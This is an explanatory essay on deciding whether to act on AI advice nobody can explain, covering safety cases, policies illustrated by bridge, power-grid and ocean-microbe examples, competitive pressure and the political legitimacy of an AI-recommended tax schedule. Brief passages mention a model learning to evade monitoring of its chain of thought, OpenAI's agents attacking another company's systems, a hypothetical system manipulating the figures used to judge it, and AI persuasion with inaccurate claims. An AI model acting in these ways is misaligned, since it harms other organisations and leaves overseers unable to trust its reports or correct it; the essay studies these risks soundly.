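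OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any developer continues reinforcement learning on a frontier model (one of the most capable). It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new capabilities make AI systems complex in ways that are hard to anticipate. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage. One guideline is to hide a model's chain of thought from the automated graders that reward it, so that the model does not learn to evade monitoring.

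By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before public release.

A safety case gives reasons to trust a system but doesn't explain the system's advice. For the bridge system, the case might be that the sensors are reliable, the system rarely raises false alarms, and the engineer can always overrule it. Even if all of this were true and well supported, she would learn nothing from it about the hangers.

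A safety case can also fail to show that anyone understands the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out that a good safety case used to be evidence of understanding because people had to understand a system to write one. AI systems can now produce documents that look coherent whether or not any person understands them, and pressure to release quickly leaves less time to check.

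Under one proposal, the person making a decision would also write a statement of what she does and does not understand. She should be able to trace the argument, explain it in her own words, predict what would follow if a piece of evidence changed, and raise plausible objections and say how the argument would have to change to meet them. She may defer to others on parts she cannot reconstruct, but she must say so and justify it. A reviewer might test her by asking her to defend the safety case without AI help or by giving her a plausible AI-written argument with a logical flaw.

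The county engineer records whether her decision depends on each thing she does not fully understand. She may not know how the system compresses its sensor data, but that gap is harmless if independent measurements confirm the compressed readings. She may also not know why a certain vibration pattern means danger. If her decision depends on the pattern, she has to find out why, justify deferring to someone who knows, or decline to decide.

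Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They found that it improved the safety argument as well as documenting it. They have not yet used it to test decision-makers' understanding, so nobody knows whether the tests would catch someone who had merely memorised the case. The method also cannot make an insight understandable. The engineer would have a precise record of what she did not know about the vibration pattern but would still have to decide about the bridge.

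### Five policies for unexplained advice

The simplest policy is to refuse advice that nobody can explain. This protects the county from mistakes it could not have spotted, but also deprives it of good advice. In the system's record of forty closures, refusing every recommendation would have kept two sound bridges open, but also thirty-eight damaged ones, unless someone had found the damage another way. The policy fails whenever doing nothing is more dangerous than following the advice. Like any requirement to justify advice, it may also encourage developers to supply rationalisations.

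The county could instead accept a simplified account and state how often it is wrong. Barrett and colleagues allow simplifications that are true enough for the decision at hand. But measuring the error takes work, and people may measure the wrong thing. Suppose a simple rule agrees with the system's advice on 97 per cent of bridges, and the system itself is right on 95 per cent. The rule could be wrong on from 2 to 8 per cent of bridges, depending on how many of its disagreements with the system are on bridges the system gets wrong. Even an accurate error rate is only an average, so the policy fails when the simplified account is wrong about the bridge at hand.

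The county could also demand a certificate, but someone must first state exactly what it should prove. Much good advice will have no certificate, so the requirement would exclude, for example, a sound judgement based on many weak signs of corrosion. The policy also fails when the certificate proves the wrong thing, such as the safety of a bridge with stronger steel than the real one.

People can adopt some advice in stages, watching the results and turning back if necessary. The engineer could close one lane, measure how the strain on the hangers changes, and then decide whether to close the other. This takes time and measuring equipment, and traffic on the open lane is at risk until she decides. The approach fails if the harm appears only after the last stage, if a small trial leaves out what makes the full plan dangerous, or if people cannot undo the earlier stages.

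Finally, the county could keep the bridge open while people study the advice. It would forgo whatever the advice would have achieved in the meantime, and the approach fails if people never understand the advice or understand it too late. Specialists took about two months to explain the Navier–Stokes proof, but a county might find nobody willing to spend that long on its bridge. If the county sets no deadline and assigns nobody to the work, waiting is the same as refusing the advice.

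### A power grid's hourly schedule

A grid operator decides every hour how much electricity each power station will produce. Suppose an AI system's schedules cost €20,000 an hour less than the operator's own, but nobody can explain how it finds them. The operator can safely refuse them because it already has a method that works, but refusing costs about €175 million a year.

If the operator waited to understand each schedule before using it, the hour would be over. It could keep its old method while engineers studied past schedules, but six months of study would cost about €88 million in lost savings.

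A simplified account might be "run the cheapest stations first and save the reservoirs for the evening". If it matched the system's schedules in 97 per cent of hours, it would differ in about 263 hours a year, and those might include the storms and heatwaves when the schedule matters most. Staff could use the account to notice strange schedules, but it would be a poor reason to approve a schedule.

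Certificates are much more useful here. Suppose customers need 100 megawatt-hours in the next hour. Station A can supply up to 60 at €20 each, and station B can supply up to 80 at €50 each. The system proposes taking 60 from A and 40 from B, at a cost of

60 × €20 + 40 × €50 = €3,200.

To prove that no schedule is cheaper, it starts from the €5,000 that 100 megawatt-hours would cost at B's price. Each megawatt-hour from A saves €30, and A can supply only 60, so the largest possible saving is €1,800 and the lowest possible cost is €3,200.

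Real grids have thousands of further constraints, so a certificate might prove only that no schedule could be more than 1 per cent cheaper. Separate software can check that no power line carries too much and that the grid has enough spare capacity if its largest station fails. A bad schedule could still pass these checks if the demand forecast or the data about the lines was wrong.

The operator can guard against some of those errors by adopting the system in stages. It could first compare the system's schedules with its own without using them, then use them for a few quiet hours each night, and then expand their use region by region. Problems would often show up within the hour, and staff could return to the old method for the next hour. But a year without a failure would be weak evidence about rare failures. Some harm would also be irreversible, because a blackout can kill people who depend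 on medical equipment.

The operator's best choice is probably to check every schedule with certificates, introduce the system in stages and keep the old method ready. Understanding would still help staff respond to unusual conditions, and engineers could work towards it while the operator was already saving money.

### One irreversible release into the ocean

Suppose an AI system designs a marine microbe that would absorb enough carbon dioxide to halt global warming. The microbe would spread through every ocean, and nobody could ever remove it. No scientist can explain why the system predicts that the microbe will stop multiplying before it damages marine life.

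Certificates help much less in this case. One could prove that the microbe stops multiplying in a particular mathematical model of the ocean, but not that the real ocean behaves like the model or that the microbe will not evolve. A simplified account would have the same weakness. One could measure its error against simulations, but could not check the simulations in a separate ocean.

Scientists could and should test the microbe in tanks and then in sealed ponds before any release. But these trials would leave out ocean currents, most marine species and decades of evolution. Even the smallest release into the open sea might become a full release, because the microbe spreads. The system's record on other problems would not settle the matter either, because nobody has done anything comparable.

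That leaves refusing and waiting, both of which allow governments to change their minds later. To compare them, score doing nothing as 0, a successful release as 100 and a disastrous one as −2,000, and suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the system is right. Releasing the microbe now would score on average

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110,

so refusing would be better. Now suppose that ten years of study would reveal the flaw in a bad plan 80 per cent of the time and never reject a good one. Warming would do more damage in the meantime, so a successful release would then be worth only 80. Waiting would score

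0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 2,000 = 32,

which is better than either releasing the microbe now or refusing for good.

The result depends on these figures, which are made up. If study revealed fewer than 64 per cent of bad plans, or if the delay reduced the value of success to 40, refusing outright would be better than waiting. The calculation also assumes that people will refuse if study exposes a flaw, but a government that has spent ten years preparing may be reluctant to stop.

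Governments could also ask the system for a less effective but reversible plan, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air and can be switched off. They could adopt it in stages, much as the grid operator does. The operator can correct many of its mistakes an hour later, whereas governments would get only one attempt with the microbe. It is therefore worth waiting years to understand why the microbe would stop multiplying, but hardly worth delaying one hour's electricity schedule to understand it.

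### The cost of falling behind

Waiting ten years to understand the microbe would achieve little if another government released it in the second year. Companies face similar pressure. A power company that spends six months studying its AI system's schedules may lose customers to a competitor that follows its own system's schedules immediately, and an AI developer that insists on understanding its models may lose its lead to one that does not. Insisting on understanding might then only put the least careful competitors in charge.

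Haste can benefit companies on average even if it eventually destroys some of them. Suppose a cautious company grows by 5 per cent a year, while a hasty one grows by 10 per cent but has a 4 per cent chance each year of a disaster that destroys it. After ten years, the cautious company is 1.63 times its original size. The hasty one has a 66 per cent chance of surviving, at 2.59 times its original size, so its average size is about 1.72 times the original. This slight advantage for haste leaves out any harm to other people, which the company may not have to pay for. About two thirds of hasty companies would also survive the decade, and their success would seem to show that caution was unnecessary.

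Rules that bind every competitor are a better answer, because then nobody gains by skipping the work. Writing on behalf of OpenAI in September 2026, Lehane called for mandatory national AI safety requirements and supported state laws until Congress acts (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). A national law would remove much of the penalty American companies face for being cautious, but it would not bind developers in other countries. It also could not stop a foreign government from releasing the microbe. Preventing that would take an international agreement.

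Some companies accept delays without such a law. OpenAI acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow its releases, and it has held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra while it works to meet its safety standards. The delays followed the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems. OpenAI's response shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up speed, but not that it would do so for long if a rival were about to overtake it.

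How much people lose by being cautious also depends on where they insist on understanding. The grid operator can use certificates to check its schedules automatically, so it loses very little. Barrett and colleagues' method similarly requires no further work on gaps that do not affect the decision. An organisation that demands a full explanation of everything will fall behind unnecessarily, and may then abandon the requirement, even for the few decisions that nobody can reverse.

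## Whether AI recommendations citizens cannot understand can be legitimate

Customers who distrust a power company's AI system may be able to change supplier, but citizens can't opt out of paying tax. A government that forces people to obey needs a right to do so as well as a good policy. As Enoch explains in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund calls a state *legitimate* if it may issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. It has *authority* if its commands can create duties.

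Suppose a country taxes all income above €10,000 at 30 per cent. An AI system recommends charging 20 per cent on income from €10,000 to €30,000, 50 per cent on income from €30,000 to €45,000, and 30 per cent above that.

| Income | Tax now | Tax under the new schedule |
|---:|---:|---:|
| €30,000 | €6,000 | €4,000 |
| €40,000 | €9,000 | €9,000 |
| €45,000 | €10,500 | €11,500 |
| €90,000 | €24,000 | €25,000 |

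The system predicts that this schedule would raise as much money as the old one and put 50,000 more people in work. Citizens can easily calculate their own bills. But the prediction depends on millions of small interactions between wages, childcare and commuting, and no economist can say why the 50 per cent band wouldn't discourage people from working more. Suppose also that the prediction is correct, though nobody can be sure yet.

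### Two versions of public reason

*Public reason* is the requirement that political power be justified by considerations citizens can reasonably accept. John Rawls, its best-known modern defender, held that power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) illustrates the idea with Estlund's example that even if the Pope had direct access to God's will, a government could not justify coercing atheists by citing Catholic doctrine.

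Rawls applied the requirement to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice and thought much tax legislation concerned neither. But a tax schedule that determined whether poor families could meet their basic needs would concern both. On such questions, Rawls allowed officials to rely on uncontroversial science but not on elaborate economic theories that are in dispute.

Rawls's view is usually read as a *consensus* version of public reason, in which citizens must share the reasons for a law or at least be able to assess them by common standards. Nearly everyone agrees that more jobs would be good, but citizens have only the system's prediction that this schedule would create them. If they must be able to follow the grounds for that prediction, the recommendation fails even though it is correct. The finance minister could instead argue that the system's earlier forecasts were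 accurate. Citizens can check that record, so the consensus version might accept the argument if the record were good enough that reasonable people did not dispute it.

Gerald Gaus defended a *convergence* version, in which citizens need not share reasons, but each must have sufficient reason of her own to prefer the rule to having no rule on the matter. A shop assistant who earns €30,000 might accept the tax schedule because it saves her €2,000, and a churchgoer might accept it because he believes he has a religious duty to help the poor. Even a teacher on €45,000, who would pay €1,000 more, probably prefers it to having no income tax and no public hospitals. None of them needs to follow the system's reasoning.

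However, they could say the same about many other schedules, including the present one. The system's insight is that the recommended schedule is better, and citizens have no reason to believe that unless they have grounds to trust the prediction. Gaus counts only reasons that people would recognise after a respectable amount of good reasoning, so a reason that no one could reach by reasoning does not count. The convergence version can also be stricter than the consensus version, because the schedule would fail if even one reasonable citizen had good grounds to prefer having no rule.

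On both versions, the recommendation, even if correct, is legitimate only if citizens have evidence they can assess. A good forecasting record might provide that evidence.

### Expertise and the right to rule

Estlund argues that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to rule, and he calls the mistake of thinking it does the "expert/boss fallacy", a term Rost cites. A doctor may know better than her neighbour what he should eat, but she can't order him to eat it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin drew a similar line in 2016. It let judges consult COMPAS risk scores in sentencing, provided the scores did not determine the sentence and came with warnings about the program's limitations.

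In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher adapts an argument for rule by experts that Estlund examined. According to this argument, some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and some people are more able to identify the better ones. Decisions are therefore more likely to be legitimate if those people make them. Danaher points out that people could favour algorithms for the same reason. He worries that *algocracy*, by which he means a system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do, could leave citizens unable to understand public decisions or take part in them.

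Estlund objects to inferring authority from superior knowledge, but a parliament can take an AI system's advice without making that inference. If legislators vote for the tax schedule the system recommends, citizens owe the tax because of the vote, not because the system knows more than they do.

Danaher worries that such a vote could become a formality. He describes three ways to automate tax enforcement. Algorithms could select people to audit only when an official asks, continuously issue recommendations for officials to accept or reject, or act with no official involved. Even in the first two cases, where officials seem to be in control, they may be unable to second-guess the system if it relies on factors too complex for them to understand. Danaher doubts that either resisting algocracy or accommodating it would succeed without endangering other things people value.

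*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. An unexplained audit might do this by leaving a taxpayer unable to defend herself. The tax schedule is less troubling on this view, because she can see what she owes and dispute a wrong bill even if nobody can explain why the schedule has a 50 per cent band.

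### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's *service conception* is more favourable to unexplained advice. On his account, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgement would. For example, people already have reason to pay a fair share towards hospitals and roads, but none of them can work out alone what that share is. A good tax authority helps them pay it, and they need not know how it chose the rates.

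*Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* notes that Raz's account concerns practical authorities, which tell people what to do, not theoretical ones, which tell them what to believe. The AI system is at most a theoretical authority, since only parliament can impose the tax. Parliament's directive gives citizens what Raz calls an *exclusionary reason*, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A taxpayer who calculates that 27 per cent would be fairer should still pay the scheduled rate.

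Citizens do need some way to tell whether they are getting the service. Suppose the number of people in work varies by about 100,000 from year to year for unrelated reasons, and treat each year's variation as independent. If economists compare the average over *n* years before the change with the average over *n* years after it, the standard error of the difference is

100,000 × √(2/n).

Economists would need 32 years of figures on each side of the tax change for an effect of 50,000 jobs to be twice the standard error, and by then many other things would have changed too. Comparing similar regions with different taxes could shorten the wait, but people and companies can move between them.

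### Rost's argument about cognitive comparability

Rost thinks this difficulty would become far worse with a superintelligent system. He argues that theories of legitimacy assume *cognitive comparability*, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. To see what happens without it, he imagines an AI system that is far more capable than any human institution and has binding authority over one limited field. People can suspend or dissolve the system, and must reauthorise it periodically. He assumes that it tries to do its job, so the problems he finds do not depend on bad intentions.

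Rost compares this system with existing institutions, including central banks. A central bank publishes minutes, its leaders testify to the legislature, and politicians can replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. But they all rely on legislators and their staff being able to judge the bank's performance, for example by seeing whether inflation is on target. Rost argues that if overseers could not judge the AI system's performance, all the checks would weaken together.

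Raz's test faces two problems here. The system's policies would change the economy in ways that make it hard to estimate what would have happened without them. The system might also anticipate how people would measure its success and influence the figures. For example, a tax schedule could create 50,000 jobs of two hours a week, which official statistics might count as employment. Overseers could choose a better measure, but Rost worries that only the system might understand whether that measure captured what people cared about.

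Rost assesses the imagined system on six dimensions and finds structural failures in four, meaning that they would persist however people built it. He thinks better institutions might solve two of them, the steady growth of the system's responsibilities and the danger of relying on a single system. The other two call for new political theory. One is how to justify decisions to people who cannot follow the reasons for them. The other is what control could mean when the system far outperforms everyone trying to challenge it. This problem comes from Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it.

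He considers the objection that his result is circular, since a system defined as beyond human understanding will always fail tests based on that understanding. He replies that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions, and that the failures reveal an assumption political theorists had never needed to state. The first reply shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but it does not fully answer the objection. The result still depends on assuming that people cannot evaluate the system, which may be false of many real systems.

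It is only partly true of the tax adviser. Voters can notice that they have lost their jobs or cannot pay their rent, and they can elect a parliament that repeals the schedule without learning why it failed. Rost himself considers sanctions the most tractable part of accountability. His argument is stronger for harm that takes a long time to appear. If the 50 per cent band slowly discouraged people from training as nurses, hospitals might not notice for fifteen years, and few people would then blame the tax.

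### What governments owe citizens by way of explanation

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of their names. One of them then orders a resident to pick up some litter. She cannot tell whether the order is genuine, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority. He argues for a general *publicity requirement* that reasonably competent citizens must be able to determine that those who govern them are following proper procedures and have the right to govern.

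Individual rights to explanation mainly help people affected by particular decisions, but Lazar thinks governments owe explanations to the whole political community. Officials can explain which rules and data they used, who authorised the decision, whether they treated similar cases alike, and whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result. These explanations need not describe how the AI model works internally.

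Such explanations can expose mistakes. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system spread people's annual income evenly over the year to check whether they had claimed too much in benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost her job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had earned nothing and correctly claimed benefits. Anyone who knew the rule could see the mistake without examining the software. But the finance ministry's explanation of the tax schedule would not expose an error in the AI's reasoning about jobs in the same way, because nobody can state that reasoning as a simple rule.

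Lazar also thinks a community loses something when it does not know why its policies are right. He compares it to a person who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well. She is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices knowing why they are right. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a parliament that relies on a system with a good record is not depending on luck. But Lazar's point is about self-government rather than accuracy, and he treats self-government as a matter of degree. Large enough benefits from adopting the schedule might outweigh the loss.

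Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) starts from what individuals need when they can't avoid an institution. They must be able to plan around its rules, correct its mistakes and have an informed say in its rules. The published tax schedule mostly meets the first two needs, because a taxpayer can use it to calculate whether overtime is worth working and to challenge a wrong bill.

The third is harder. If the ministry asked the public to comment on the 50 per cent band, people would need to know the main reasons for it. Vredenburgh's standard is less demanding than public reason, since officials need only state the rule and give some information about why it is appropriate. Even so, "the system predicts more jobs" gives citizens little to discuss. A made-up story about commuters would give them more to discuss, but Vredenburgh points out that false explanations are useless or harmful,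 because people who believe them will misrepresent their own interests.

Officials and citizens may also disagree about whether an explanation is good enough. Binns argues that if officials' standards always prevail, accountability becomes a formality, but if each citizen's standards prevail, people can reject even the most accurate and responsible system. He proposes settling these disputes with principles that all reasonable people could accept. He thinks the public might conclude that officials have failed to justify a decision if they can say only that a neural network produced it. But he adds that a system's goals sometimes matter more than how it arrived at its output.

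### Policies built on models that citizens cannot follow

Citizens already obey many policies whose basis they could not explain. Central banks set interest rates, and governments have closed schools during epidemics, partly using mathematical models that few voters could understand. If those policies are legitimate, perhaps the AI system's tax schedule is too.

One reply is that some accountable person can follow the existing models. An economist at the central bank can explain why its model predicts higher unemployment, change an assumption and show a parliamentary committee how that affects the prediction. Rost similarly observes that a diligent enough citizen could follow a judge's 200-page opinion, even though it may be hard to read.

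This is a real difference, but the economist may be mistaken or may want to protect her employer, so citizens also depend on economists who advise the opposition, who can follow the model too and would gain by exposing a serious error. As with the bridge advice, human reviewers could not test the AI system's reasoning in this way, though they could still test its forecasts. Human experts can also share a mistake, as many did before the financial crisis of 2008, so a model that someone understands is not necessarily better than one nobody understands.

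The reply also sets a stricter standard for AI advice than democracies set for their own laws. Tax codes often result from bargaining. One party wins a lower rate for farmers and another wins an allowance for parents, and perhaps nobody can explain why the combination is the right one. Citizens still owe the tax because their representatives voted for it. A law can therefore be legitimate even if nobody understands why it is the best available.

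But legislators who strike a bargain know what they wanted and what they gave up, and voters can hold them accountable for it. If legislators adopt the AI system's schedule every year because they can't assess any alternative, their votes tell voters little about their judgement. Nobody is then really choosing the schedule, which is a bigger problem than nobody understanding it.

### Justifying reliance on the system

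Parliament could instead justify relying on the system, without justifying the reasoning behind each recommendation. Lazar accepts that officials may sometimes explain a decision-making system when they can't explain every decision. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests publishing stable principles that set out a model's goals and what it will not do. People would also receive short, plain reasons for decisions with serious consequences, and a predictable way to contest them.

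For the tax system, parliament might pass a law that states its goals, limits how much anyone's tax can rise, requires the ministry to publish its past forecasts, and expires after three years. Citizens could examine the reasons for the law, as public reason requires. The system would have no right to rule, so Estlund's objection would not apply. Relying on the system would also differ from obeying the Pope, because an atheist can check a record of forecasts without accepting a religion.

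The record would have to be relevant, though. Countries rarely redesign their income tax, so there might be no earlier schedules by which to judge the system. Governments could run trials, as the United States did between 1968 and 1982, when researchers gave some low-income families a guaranteed income that shrank as they earned more. But a trial with a few thousand families could not show how a national tax would affect wages and prices. Lazar adds that patients who take a tested but unexplained medicine also have reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match their own. Reliable tests, trust and shared interests are often missing when governments use AI, and a finance ministry would have to create them.

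A forecasting record also can't show what is fair. Suppose one schedule would create 50,000 jobs but leave 10,000 more children in poverty, while another would create 20,000 jobs and lift 10,000 children out of poverty. Citizens can choose between these without understanding the model, provided they have reason to trust the figures. Parliament should therefore ask the system for several schedules and their likely effects, not a single recommendation. The system could still influence the result by leaving out a schedule that people would have preferred, so opposition parties should be able to submit their own for it to assess.

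A justification for relying on the system can also be too general. If the law required officials to follow every recommendation, it would authorise doubling the tax on left-handed people if the system recommended it. Officials must check each recommendation against limits set by parliament. The new tax schedule would satisfy a rule that people with equal incomes pay equal tax, and another that nobody's bill rises by more than €1,000. But like the engineer's list of questions about a new bridge design, these limits cover only the harms that somebody anticipated.

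The law's expiry date gives parliament a regular chance to reconsider, but parliament might use it to expand the system's role. Rost describes three ways a successful system's role could grow. Legislators might add new responsibilities because it performed well, a crisis might lead to its use beyond its mandate, or the boundaries of its task might be unclear. Tax affects benefits and benefits affect wages, so there is a plausible case for giving a system that designs one control of the others. Parliament might approve each extension in a fair vote and still have little left to decide after twenty years.

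Public approval would not settle whether the arrangement was legitimate in the philosophers' sense. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that those in power use it rightfully, and cites research showing that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when officials give reasons they can understand. Few governments could collect taxes without that belief, but a persuasive system could also produce it with false reasons. In the British persuasion experiments, people could barely tell when an AI's factual claims were inaccurate. Opposition parties and independent auditors would need to check the case for relying on the system, including any part the system wrote.

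If the schedule destroyed jobs instead of creating them, people who had earned less or lost work would have a serious complaint, but a new parliament could return to the 30 per cent rate the following year. A parliament that voted to release the carbon-absorbing microbe would be deciding for every later parliament and for other countries whose citizens had no vote. Publishing the system's goals and record would not be enough to justify that decision.
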